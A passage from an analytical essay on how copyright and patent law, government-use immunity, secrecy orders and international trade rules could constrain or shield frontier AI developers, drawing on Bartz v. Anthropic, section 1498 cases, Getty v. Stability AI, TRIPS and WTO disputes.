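*Bartz v. Anthropic* is the best real test of these ideas so far. Judge Alsup found that training on books was fair use but keeping a pirated library was not, which left only the claims about the pirated copies. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and a new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before lawyers' fees and other costs.

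Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the authors gave up their claims over what Anthropic had done with those works up to 25 August 2025, but kept any claims about later conduct or about what Anthropic's models produce. The agreement expressly grants no licence to train on anything.

Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them. It had to do so within 30 days of the final judgment, unless another legal duty required it to preserve them. It could keep its scans of printed books and did not have to destroy any models. Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released models had the pirated datasets in their training data.

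One author who objected to the settlement asked for AI models to be deleted, and another asked for an end to training on scanned books. Judge Martínez-Olguín overruled both objections because the requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

The settlement is now small relative to Anthropic's revenue and costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that, according to the company's October 2026 securities filing, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The settlement equals about 17 days of that revenue, or a month of those costs. But Anthropic's revenue was only $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, shortly before it settled, so it was agreeing to pay more than six months' revenue. The agreement let it pay in four instalments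 over two years.

The settlement did not end Anthropic's legal exposure. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out filed their own suits, and that several law firms and one class member appealed the settlement's approval. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over songs they say it took from pirate sites. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports that the publishers expect their case to be among the largest US copyright cases brought outside a class action.

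### The $75 billion threat

Copyright damages are not always as affordable as the $1.5 billion settlement. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or up to $75 billion for roughly 500,000 works. That is about 65 times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* says that losing a case of this size could have bankrupted the company.

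Damages on that scale could deter a frontier developer even without an injunction. If D in the table is $75 billion, the expected cost is at least $37.5 billion, nearly twice the assumed gain. This is the strongest evidence from the *Bartz* case against the view that intellectual property only adds to developers' costs.

But the maximum was never the likely result. A jury could have awarded as little as $750 a work, the usual minimum, or about $362 million in total. If a developer expects a 5% chance of $75 billion and a 95% chance of $1.5 billion (both assumed), D averages about $5.2 billion, and the frontier developer in the table still proceeds. Directors who fear ruin will give the 5% chance more weight than it has in this average, and that fear probably explains much of Anthropic's willingness to settle.

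Statutory damages also become less of a threat as a developer grows, because they depend on the number of works infringed, not the defendant's size. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion by October 2026. The same $75 billion would be 5% of that valuation.

The authors had reasons to settle too. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit to review the decision to let them sue as a group, and if that decision had been reversed, most of them could not have afforded to sue alone. A huge verdict might also have been reduced or overturned, since courts have suggested that enormous statutory damages for a large class can violate the defendant's right to due process. Most of the class accepted money. Owners claimed payment for 91.3% of the works, and valid opt-outs covered only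 1,802 of them.

Buying the books lawfully would also have been cheap, at roughly $105 million. If pirating them risks a $1.5 billion payment, it saves money only when the chance of having to pay is below 7%, leaving aside the time saved. Other developers now have a good reason to buy their books, but they can still train on them.

*Bartz* could have ended in an order to stop only if Alsup had ruled that the training itself was unlawful. The authors would then have needed to show that the released models contained their books or depended on infringing copies, and to turn down the money. A judge would still have had to decide that withdrawing Claude was fair to Anthropic and its customers.

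Bankruptcy was the more plausible route. Anthropic might have collapsed if the authors had won an award near the maximum and kept it on appeal, and investors had been unwilling to pay. But its creditors would have wanted to sell its models and computing contracts to the highest bidder, probably another frontier developer.

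## Government power to use patented inventions without permission

A judge can order a developer to stop infringing a patent in its own business, but if the developer is using the invention for the US government, section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code leaves the patent's owner with only a claim for money against the government.

### How section 1498 works

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, so until 1910 a patent owner usually had no remedy when the government used an invention. That year, Congress allowed patent owners to sue the government, but the law did not mention contractors. In 1918, the Supreme Court held in *Cramp v. Curtis* that the law did not protect a shipyard that had built destroyers for the Navy, so the owner of a turbine patent could sue the shipyard.

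During the First World War, Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, warned Congress that contractors were hesitating to build equipment that might get them sued, according to Rowles's *The Pentagon Wants Dual-Use Innovation. Patent Law Might Punish It* (2026). Congress extended the law to contractors within months, on 1 July 1918. In 1942, during the Second World War, it added a paragraph to clarify contractors' protection, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

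The law, whose text appears in OpenJurist's *28 USC 1498*, now works like this:

1. A company uses or makes a patented invention "for the Government and with the authorization or consent of the Government". It may be a contractor, a subcontractor or anyone else.
2. The consent normally comes from a standard clause, numbered 52.227-1 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. The basic clause covers inventions embodied in goods that the government accepts. A broader version, which agencies normally use for research contracts, covers every US-patented invention that the company or its subcontractors use in performing the contract.
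3. If the owner sues the company, the company shows that it meets both requirements, and the case against it ends. The owner has to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which has no juries.
4. If that court finds the patent valid and infringed, it awards "reasonable and entire compensation", typically a royalty plus interest. It cannot issue an injunction or triple the damages.

The government does not need an emergency to use this power. Adamczyk, Lewis and Morrison explain in *§ 1498* (2021) that it does not have to negotiate first or even tell the owner. They expect the compensation will usually be lower than the owner's price. Independent inventors, non-profits and companies with up to 500 employees can sometimes also recover their legal costs.

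Copyright owners are in much the same position, except that no standard clause gives the government's consent, so a contractor usually has to infer consent from an official's instructions. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit threw out a $12.7 million copyright award against the government over software for military health records. One reason, according to Law360's *Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Copyright Award Against Gov't*, was that the trial judge had added damages for wilful infringement. Section 1498 also covers the special right in chip layouts, but not trade secrets or claims that arise abroad.

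Under *27.201-1 General*, another part of the purchasing rulebook, the government may require a company that sells it commercial products or services to reimburse it for patent claims. A developer that sells an agency an ordinary subscription could therefore have to pay, although the patent owner still could not stop the sale.

The law professor Dennis Crouch considers section 1498 a key reason the defence industry has so few patent suits even though it patents heavily (*Patent Suit Over NASA's Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity*).

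### How far the immunity reaches

The Federal Circuit has read the law broadly. In *Zoltek v. United States* (2012), a case about carbon-fibre material for the F-22 fighter, it confirmed that a contractor is immune whenever the patent owner can sue the government over the contractor's infringement. The court reasoned that patent owners could otherwise interrupt the supply of important military equipment.

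In *Astornet v. BAE Systems* (2015), the owner of a patent on airport security accused contractors of inducing the government to infringe, rather than of infringing themselves. The court held that the contractors were immune from that claim too. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, says that this immunity does not cover a contractor that chooses a patented method on its own initiative, when the contract does not require the method and the government has not authorised it.

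The most generous decision came in February 2026. Paul and David Arlton own a patent on a drone with two rotors that spin in opposite directions. Their company had developed the technology under contracts with the Navy, the Air Force and Special Operations Command, and closed after the Air Force told them in 2016 that there would be no more work. By then, another company, AeroVironment, was a subcontractor to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, building Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA later flew on Mars. The Arltons sued AeroVironment in 2020.

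The Arltons argued that the government could not consent to the infringement because a statute on small-business research required it to give the follow-on work to their company. Judge Stark, writing for the Federal Circuit in *Arlton v. AeroVironment, Inc* (2026), rejected this argument. Even if the government had given the contract to the wrong company, it could still take on that company's patent liability.

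AeroVironment had also built a copy of the helicopter for use on Earth, which it called Terry. One of its engineers testified that Terry was built mainly as a visual aid for marketing. The company showed it on the television programme *60 Minutes*, at a trade conference and to potential investors, including SpaceX. The court held that AeroVironment was immune for both building and showing Terry. The laboratory later used Terry for sound tests, and the government confirmed its consent during the lawsuit, years after Terry was built. The demonstrations did not count as commercial use because there was no evidence that AeroVironment had profited from them or offered Terry for sale.

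The ruling suggests that a company can build something for its own purposes and still gain immunity when the government finds a use for it. But the ruling is not binding precedent, and the Arltons asked the court to rehear the case.

### The dispute over Moderna's vaccine

Two days before the *Arlton* decision, a federal judge in Delaware read the same law much more narrowly. The biotechnology companies Arbutus and Genevant had sued Moderna over the fatty particles that protect the active ingredient in its COVID-19 vaccine. The US Army had bought about 500 million doses for $8.2 billion, under a contract with the broader consent clause. About six million doses went to federal employees and nearly all the rest to the general public.

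Judge Joshua Wolson accepted that the government had consented, but held that most of the doses were not "for the Government". In the ruling, which Arbutus Biopharma's *Form 8-K* (2026) reproduces, Wolson relied on a 1901 dictionary to conclude that the government itself must be the intended recipient. Doses for federal employees qualified because the government needs healthy staff just as it needs phones and staples, but doses for the public did not. Wolson added that if a benefit to the public were enough, the "for the Government" requirement would add nothing to the consent requirement, since the government presumably sees some public benefit in whatever it authorises.

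Arbutus and Moderna settled in March 2026, days before a jury trial, but left this question open. Moderna agreed to pay $950 million in July and another $1.3 billion if the Federal Circuit upholds Wolson's reading (IPWatchdog's *Moderna Settles with Genevant and Arbutus, Ending LNP Patent Dispute* (2026)). If the court finds Moderna immune for only some of the public's doses, the second payment will shrink in proportion, according to ip fray's *Moderna appeals to save $1.3 billion patent dispute payout* (2026). The full $1.3 billion is about $2.63 for each of the 494 million doses, or 16% of the Army's price.

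The U.S. Department of Justice supports Moderna, pointing out that Wolson's rule would protect the government if it made vaccines itself and gave them to the public, but not a company that made them on its behalf. Officials also stockpile medicines without knowing who will need them, so under the rule nobody could tell in advance whether the supplier was immune. In an older case, the courts treated satellites that the United Kingdom would own as made for the US government, because the programme was vital to American defence. These are good arguments, and they answer Wolson's worry about consent, because the department accepts that the government can approve work that is not done for it. Its example is an oil company that leased offshore drilling rights and needed official approval for its platforms, but drilled for itself.

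Novartis, several former judges and a group representing start-ups warn that a ruling for Moderna would undermine patent rights (Davis (2026), in *Fed. Circ. Asked Not To Shift Moderna Vax Patent Case To Gov't*). Their concern about sending patent owners to the Court of Federal Claims has some basis. Arbutus has also sued the government there, and in July the government asked that court to dismiss much of the suit, arguing that the judgment against Moderna, which is still under appeal, prevented the court from hearing that part.

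The Federal Circuit heard the Moderna appeal on 5 November 2026. The judges looked critically at Wolson's decision, and one repeatedly asked why the vaccine programme was not "for the government" (Schliep (2026), in *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*). The court had not ruled by early December. A reversal looks more likely than not, although questions at a hearing do not reliably predict the result.

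### One model for the military and the public

A frontier developer can sell the same model to the military, companies and the public. The table shows how the two readings of section 1498 apply to a developer that infringes a patent, assuming the developer has the government's consent for all work under government contracts.

| What the developer does | If Moderna wins | If Arbutus wins |
|---|---|---|
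| Runs the model for the military or for agency staff | Immune | Immune |
| Runs it for the public under a government contract | Probably immune | Not immune |
| Trains it under a government contract, then also sells it commercially | Training probably immune | Uncertain |
| Trains it privately and sells it commercially | Not immune | Not immune |

Training is the hardest activity to classify because a developer trains a model once and then uses it for every customer. In the Moderna case, the parties could count doses and divide them between federal employees and everyone else. Courts have held that the government need not be the only beneficiary of a contractor's work, so a training run that the Defense Department commissioned could be immune even if the developer later sold the model to the public. The developer could still be sued over its commercial service under any patent that covers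 running the model.

If the developer instead trains the model before winning a military contract, the standard clause would not cover the training, because it was not done under a contract. The government could try to consent later, as it did for Terry. But a court would have to go well beyond *Arlton* to protect the developer, because Terry earned nothing and a frontier model can earn billions of dollars from private customers.

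As in the oil company's case, a developer that submits its model for government testing or obtains a government licence has official approval but is still working for itself, so the approval would not give it immunity.

Section 1498 leaves much of a developer's business open to injunctions. If a developer earns $40 billion a year, including $2 billion from federal agencies (both figures are invented), a patent owner could still seek an injunction against the services that bring in the other $38 billion. The judge would apply the *eBay* test, and the government could argue that commercial revenue pays for the models its military uses. That argument might well persuade the judge, but it protects the developer less than immunity would.

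The government could also widen the protection by commissioning the training itself. In the invented example, the court-set royalty of $250 million a run is about 0.025% of an annual defence budget of roughly $1 trillion, so it would hardly deter a government that considered the model essential.

Rowles, a patent lawyer whose firm has represented Moderna in other matters, wants Congress to go further and protect any product that a company develops or makes with the government's authorisation, whether it benefits the government or the public. Rowles has in mind defence start-ups that build one AI platform for both military and civilian buyers. Depending on the wording, such an amendment could cover much of what a frontier developer sells.

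### Powers in other countries

In Britain the equivalent power is called Crown use. Under the Patents Act 1977, a government department, or a company it authorises in writing, may use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown" without the owner's consent. The department can authorise the use after it has taken place. It has to pay the owner, and the payment can include profits the owner lost by not getting the contract.

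British judges decided a question similar to the Moderna one in 1965. The health ministry had bought a cheaper version of Pfizer's patented antibiotic tetracycline for National Health Service hospitals. Pfizer argued that the drug was for the patients and not for the Crown. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against Pfizer by three votes to two, holding that treating patients was a service of the Crown. The 1977 Act also lets the government use patented inventions for wider purposes in a declared emergency, including promoting the productivity of industry. A government that wanted to keep a commercial AI developer running could try to use these emergency powers.

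Germany's federal government can order the use of a patented invention for the public welfare. China's patent office can grant a compulsory licence in a national emergency or when the public interest requires it. International rules allow such licences within limits. China also has a law that requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to national security agencies. Calvin and Leung report that American officials read it as putting every Chinese company under direct government orders, while others think its main purpose is to keep data on Chinese servers. If the American officials are right, a Chinese developer's patents and secrets would offer it little protection against the state.

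### Secrecy orders

Governments can also prevent a patent from being granted. If the head of a US defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent (Federal Register (2025)). Orders run for a year at a time, and the government can keep renewing them. An inventor can claim compensation for harm the order causes, but risks prison for disclosing the invention.

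Calvin and Leung report 5,792 secrecy orders in force in 2018. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's table based on patent office data, lists 6,471 at the end of September 2024. The number of new orders has risen much faster, from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. The Navy requested 168 of the 2024 orders and the Air Force 113. A more recent talk, *Your patent sucks*, puts the total in force at 6,543.

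Most of these orders concern inventions by government employees or contractors. In the 2018 fiscal year, the government imposed 43 of its 85 new orders on private inventors (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), but Aftergood's table shows 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. The figures do not show how many orders concern AI, and as of 2018 the government had not published its criteria for issuing them.

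An activist who files a patent application on a dangerous training method to refuse licences could receive a secrecy order. The order would be more likely if the method looked useful to the military, and it would block the patent, so the activist could not sue anyone. It would at least keep other developers from using the application as instructions. But the government's own experts would have read it, and another developer that found the method independently could use it.

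Secrecy orders are a poor way to slow AI because they cover only inventions in patent applications, and AI researchers tend to either publish their methods quickly or keep them as trade secrets.

### The Wright brothers' patent

Aviation is an earlier example of private patents covering a technology that a government wanted for war. Wilbur and Orville Wright received a US patent in 1906 on their method of balancing an aircraft by twisting the wings and using the rudder. They sued a rival manufacturer, Glenn Curtiss, in 1909. An appeals court upheld the patent in January 1914 and read it broadly because it considered the invention a pioneering one. Curtiss changed his controls and kept building aircraft, so the Wright company sued again.

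By the end of 1916 the company's successor, Wright-Martin, was demanding royalties from the whole industry, and Curtiss held important patents of his own. In March 1917, with the United States about to enter the First World War, Congress set aside $1 million to buy the basic aircraft patents or take them by compulsory purchase. A government advisory committee on aeronautics urged the manufacturers to pool their patents instead, which they did in July. Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss until each had received $2 million.

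The pool let manufacturers in one industry fill military orders without fear of an injunction. A year later, Congress extended the 1910 law to contractors, which gave similar protection to every government supplier.

*The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up* (2015), by Ron Katznelson and John Howells, disputes the usual account that the patent fight had held back American aviation so badly that the country's pilots had to fly French and British aircraft in the war. It finds that manufacturers could meet prewar demand, which was low because the Army and Navy bought few aircraft. On their account, the government was the dominant buyer and used the threat of compulsory purchase to get lower royalties.

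If the usual account is right, the Wright patent slowed aviation for years in peacetime, which is encouraging for people who want to slow AI. If Katznelson and Howells are right, it did not slow aviation. Curtiss kept building aircraft throughout the litigation, which fits their argument. On either account, the patent owners lost the power to refuse licenses as soon as the government wanted aircraft in large numbers. Orville Wright and his successors were asking for royalties, so the case does not show what would have happened if they had refused to license anyone.

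In 1917 the US government could dictate terms to the aircraft industry because it was the industry's main customer. Private customers now buy most of what frontier AI developers sell, so the government cannot do the same with AI. It would have to rely more on section 1498, new legislation or persuading judges.

### Patents on the atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to use a patent to restrain a dangerous technology. In 1934, in London, he applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. He understood that it might lead to a bomb, so in 1936 he assigned the patent to the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, to keep it secret. Britain did not publish it until 1949.

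The patent's secrecy made little difference, because other scientists could reach the same idea on their own. Szilard had not yet identified a material that would sustain a chain reaction. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence that uranium atoms could split, and published it within weeks. Szilard then asked other physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results in the spring of 1939.

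The historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *Patenting the Bomb* (2008) how US officials in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during World War II, secretly filed roughly 2,100 patent applications on the project's inventions. No law yet regulated atomic energy, and the officials wanted to prevent companies or scientists from claiming to own the technology after the war. Wellerstein argues that patents now look inadequate for controlling such a weapon but were among the few legal tools available at the time.

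In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing the material that fuels them. The Act cancelled existing patents of that kind and promised their owners compensation. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 for a patent that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues held on slowing down neutrons, a process that reactors depend on. Congress relaxed the ban for civilian technology in 1954 but kept it for weapons.

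The ban on nuclear weapons patents prevented private patent owners from interfering with the US government's weapons work. It did not restrain the weapons themselves, which the government went on building. The government's control came from other parts of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave it ownership of the nuclear fuel and almost all the plants that could make it.

A government that regarded frontier AI as a weapon could pass a similar law, but it would meet more resistance. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb programme, and hardly any private business depended on nuclear patents. Private companies own today's frontier models, and their investors would expect far more than $300,000 in compensation.

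The American patent rules also had no force in the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

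## Intellectual property across borders

Because patents and copyrights are territorial, a developer can to some extent choose which ones it has to respect by choosing where it operates. A developer that trains a model in Japan, keeps the weights on servers in Britain and sells access in Germany is subject to different national rights at each stage.

| Country | What the developer does there | Copyright | Patents |
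|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Copies works and trains the model | The Japanese exception usually permits it | Japanese patents on the training method |
| Britain | Stores the weights and runs the model | The weights are probably not an infringing copy | British patents on running the model |
| Germany | Sells access | Owners can sue over protected text or pictures in the answers | German patents on the service, perhaps |

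Britain's copyright example is *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided on 4 November 2025. Getty, a photograph licensing company, had sued over Stable Diffusion, a model trained on millions of pictures from the web. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures but argued that none of the copying took place in Britain. Getty had reason to suspect that some did, because some of Stability's staff worked there. But Stability had kept few records, and its witnesses testified that all the training ran on cloud servers abroad. Getty dropped its claim about the training at the end of the trial. It has a separate suit in the United States, where most of the training happened.

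Getty also challenged the model itself under a British law against dealing in an "infringing copy" made elsewhere. The judge accepted that the law covers intangible articles such as software (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). She still ruled against Getty because Stable Diffusion does not store or reproduce Getty's pictures (Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*). Getty won only on its trade marks, because early versions of the model sometimes produced images with its watermark.

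The judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that the term can cover a model that contains no copy, according to Tobitt (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, which was due in November 2026. No ruling was public by early December. If Getty wins, copyright owners could challenge a model trained abroad when someone brings it into Britain, even if the training was lawful where it happened. A developer that kept its weights on foreign servers and sold only access to the model might still avoid liability.

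Patent owners have a similar difficulty with training abroad. TRIPS gives the owner of a patented process rights over products that come directly from it, including imported ones, so an owner might argue that a trained model is such a product. This argument would probably fail in the United States, because the Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that the equivalent American rule covers manufactured goods and not information. The argument has better prospects in Germany, whose highest civil court held in 2012 that encoded video data can be the product of a patented process, though in the example above the weights never enter Germany.

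### Selling into a large market

A rights holder can ask a court to stop sales in the court's country, and if the market is large, that threat can lead to a worldwide settlement. In 2022 the Chinese phone maker OPPO stopped selling phones in Germany after Nokia won patent injunctions there. The two companies signed a global licence in January 2024.

A frontier developer could lose a market in the same way, but it would lose only the revenue from that market. If Germany hypothetically provided 5% of its income, the developer could leave the German market and fund training with the other 95%. Developers have withheld models from whole regions before. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, but kept developing them.

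The EU has tried to use access to its market to influence training elsewhere. Under Recital 106 of the EU AI Act, any developer placing a general-purpose model on the European market should respect copyright owners' opt-outs, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which it trained the model. A developer that trains in Japan, where it could normally ignore an opt-out, would therefore have to honour it to sell in Germany. If the developer trains one model for the whole world, the opt-out takes effect everywhere.

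The legal basis is weaker than the wording suggests, because a recital explains a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The Act's binding rule on copyright policies concerns compliance with EU law, and a developer can argue that EU law does not cover copies made in Japan. The European Commission enforces the duty, so an author can complain to the Commission but gets no damages under the Act. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market. For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million. The rule only requires developers to filter their data, and a fine that large is enough to make them do it.

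### What TRIPS lets governments do

TRIPS obliges WTO members to grant patents and let owners enforce them, but Article 31 allows a government to use a patented invention, or authorise a company to use it, without the owner's consent. The main conditions are:

1. The government must consider each case on its merits.
2. The would-be user must first have spent a reasonable time seeking a licence on reasonable commercial terms. A government can skip this step in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use.
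3. The permission must be non-exclusive and limited to its purpose, and it must be open to termination once the reason for it has gone.
4. The use must be predominantly to supply the domestic market.
5. The owner must receive adequate payment, taking into account the economic value of the permission.
6. A court or other independent authority must be able to review both the decision and the payment.

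In the invented example, the founders who own a patent on efficient training refuse every offer from the developer. Their refusal satisfies the second condition of Article 31, which makes a compulsory licence easier to grant. The fourth condition, that the licence mainly supply the domestic market, gives them more protection. A developer that earned 70% of its revenue abroad could hardly claim to meet it, although the government might argue that the training itself was for domestic use.

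Chips have stronger protection than training methods. Article 31 of the TRIPS Agreement allows governments to authorise the use of patented semiconductor technology without the owner's consent only for public non-commercial purposes or to remedy anti-competitive conduct. A government could authorise the use of a patented chip design in a military data centre, but not by a commercial developer that had merely failed to agree a price with the owner.

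The Paris Convention, an older treaty whose patent rules TRIPS incorporates, can also hinder an activist who buys patents to keep them unused. It lets countries grant compulsory licences on an unused patent, normally three years after the grant or four years after the application, whichever is later. Many countries have such a rule, though the United States has no general one. The owner can avoid the licence by giving "legitimate reasons" for not using the invention, but it is unclear whether fear of a dangerous technology would count.

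Article 44 of TRIPS requires that courts have the authority to issue injunctions ordering infringers to stop, but it does not require them to use it, so the US practice of often awarding only money is at least arguably consistent with the agreement. A country may also limit the owner to payment when a government has authorised the use and met the conditions in Article 31, as the United States does for use by its contractors.

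Copyright has no equivalent of Article 31 of TRIPS. Article 13 confines exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A state could argue that Japan's exception for AI training fails this test, especially now that developers pay publishers for training data, but no WTO panel has ruled on such an exception.

### The security exception

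A state that wants to go beyond these rules can invoke Article 73. It allows a WTO member to take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The WTO's agreement on trade in goods has an almost identical exception, so rulings on one help interpret the other.

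In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia on their way to countries such as Kazakhstan. Russia argued that each state judges its own security and that the panel had no power to review the matter. The panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed, because that is a question of fact. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough. A state may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must plausibly protect those interests. Russia still won, because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

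The panel in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) applied the same test to TRIPS. After Saudi Arabia cut off relations with Qatar in June 2017, a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ began retransmitting sports channels belonging to the Qatari company beIN. Saudi Arabia made it practically impossible for beIN to hire Saudi lawyers and did not prosecute beoutQ. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, and that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari company could plausibly protect Saudi security. But it found no plausible connection between security and the failure to prosecute beoutQ, which also harmed rights owners from other countries.

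Under these rulings, competition with China over AI would not by itself allow the United States to suspend patents or copyrights, even though governments now describe AI as a security matter. A military confrontation over Taiwan almost certainly would allow it. The exception for military supplies might also apply in peacetime, since it covers goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to armed forces, but it is unclear whether an AI model counts as goods. A government would seldom need Article 73, the security exception, to keep an AI developer operating, because Article 31 already lets it authorise the use of a patent in return for payment. It would need Article 73 mainly to avoid paying or to override copyright.

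### How a WTO case proceeds

Only governments can bring a WTO case, so Getty or the patent-owning founders would first have to persuade one to act for them. The complaining state asks for talks and, if they fail, for a panel. The other side can block the panel only once, as The Brussels Times' *EU challenges Chinese patent court powers in pivotal WTO dispute* explains. After the panel reports, either side can appeal. A state that loses gets a reasonable period to change its rules. If it does not, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. The loser normally owes nothing for past harm.

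The EU's WTO case against China over anti-suit injunctions, court orders that forbid a party from suing elsewhere, shows how long such a case takes. *Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights*, a page from the US trade representative, gives the starting date, and the WTO arbitrators' award, *China* (2025), gives the other steps up to the date of the award.

| Step | Date | Time since the start |
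|---|---|---|
| EU asks for talks | 18 February 2022 | – |
| WTO sets up a panel | 27 January 2023 | 11 months |
| Panel reports to the two sides | 21 February 2025 | 3 years |
| EU appeals | 22 April 2025 | 3 years 2 months |
| Arbitrators decide | 21 July 2025 | 3 years 5 months |

At one new frontier model every three months, developers would have released 13 models between the request for talks and the award.

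The EU got a final ruling only because both sides had agreed to use arbitrators. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States refuses to approve new judges, according to Observador's *Organização Mundial do Comércio dá razão à União Europeia num dos litígios* (2025). A state that loses before a panel can still appeal, even though the Appellate Body has no members. The WTO cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate.

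Saudi Arabia appealed in this way in 2020, and the WTO never adopted the ruling on beoutQ. The United States did the same in 2023, after panels rejected its claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium were a security measure. SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* reports that it did so again in 2026, after losing a case to China over tax credits. The EU, China and many other members have joined a standing arrangement for arbitrating appeals instead, but the United States and Russia have not. So the United States, which has most of the leading frontier developers, can prevent any WTO ruling against it from taking effect.

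Even when the Appellate Body worked, a WTO ruling did not always change the losing country's law. In 2000 a panel found that the United States had broken TRIPS by exempting many bars and shops from paying songwriters for the broadcast music they played. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years of European losses and has kept the exemption.

### Russia's zero rate

Under Article 1360 of Russia's Civil Code, the government can authorise a company to use a patent without the owner's consent when defence, security or public health urgently requires it. The company normally pays the owner 0.5% of its income from the invention. On 6 March 2022, ten days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Decree 299 cut this to zero for owners from the 48 states Russia then considered "unfriendly", according to Baker McKenzie's *Russia adopts zero compensation to patent owners from unfriendly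 countries*.

Sojuzpatent's *Government-Authorized Use of Patents in Russia* (2022) rejects many commentators' view that the decree ended patent protection in Russia, since the government still has to authorise each use. But a rate of zero is very hard to reconcile with the "adequate" payment that Article 31 requires. In FIPS's *Background Paper on the Zero Remuneration Rate* (2022), the Russian patent office defends the system under Article 30 of TRIPS, which allows limited exceptions and does not mention payment.

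The best-documented use of Article 1360 involves semaglutide, the active ingredient in the diabetes drug Ozempic. The Danish owner, Novo Nordisk, stopped supplying Russia in 2023, and the government authorised Russian companies to make their own versions. Novo Nordisk objected that there was no emergency and that nobody had notified or paid it. Russia's Supreme Court upheld the orders in 2025, finding that the loss of supplies threatened many patients' health (GxP News' *The Supreme Court of Russia allowed the production of Ozempic versions* (2025)). By 2024 Russian companies had almost the whole domestic market, with sales of 8.8 billion roubles. At 0.5%, Novo Nordisk's share would be 44 million roubles, or about half a million dollars.

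It is unclear whether the rate was actually zero. The Pharma Letter's *Russian generics producers start paying compensations to Novo Nordisk* (2025) reports that two manufacturers said they had begun to pay. Such payments go into restricted accounts in Russia, and Novo Nordisk said it had received no licence fees. The government has kept renewing its permissions. The latest, from May 2026, covers semaglutide tablets until the end of 2027, according to Promomed's *The government decree confirmed the feasibility of releasing the first domestic semaglutide* (2026).

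A Moscow court has also ordered Novo Nordisk to license two patents to another Russian company for 1.75% of the licensee's sales. GxP News' *Russian court grants Biokhimik compulsory licence for Novo Nordisk’s semaglutide patents* (2026) notes that the ruling was open to appeal. Novo Nordisk had explained that demand was high and that other countries came first. The court held that preferring foreign patients did not justify refusing a licence. An activist who withheld an important AI method from a country like Russia could expect a similar ruling.

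No state appears to have challenged Decree 299 at the WTO. Russia would presumably invoke Article 73, and the war would make it easy to prove an emergency. It would be harder to show that refusing to pay the owner of a diabetes drug patent protects Russia's security. If Russia lost, it could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### China's anti-suit injunctions

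China's dispute with the EU concerned royalties for patents that phone makers have to use because they are essential to standards such as 5G. A patent owner that can threaten to stop sales in Germany or India has a strong bargaining position. According to China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU’s Loss Regarding China’s Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025), China's Supreme People's Court held in August 2020 that Chinese courts could forbid owners to enforce their patents abroad while a Chinese case was running, with fines of 1 million yuan a day for disobeying. Fines for a full year would total 365 million yuan, or about $50 million.

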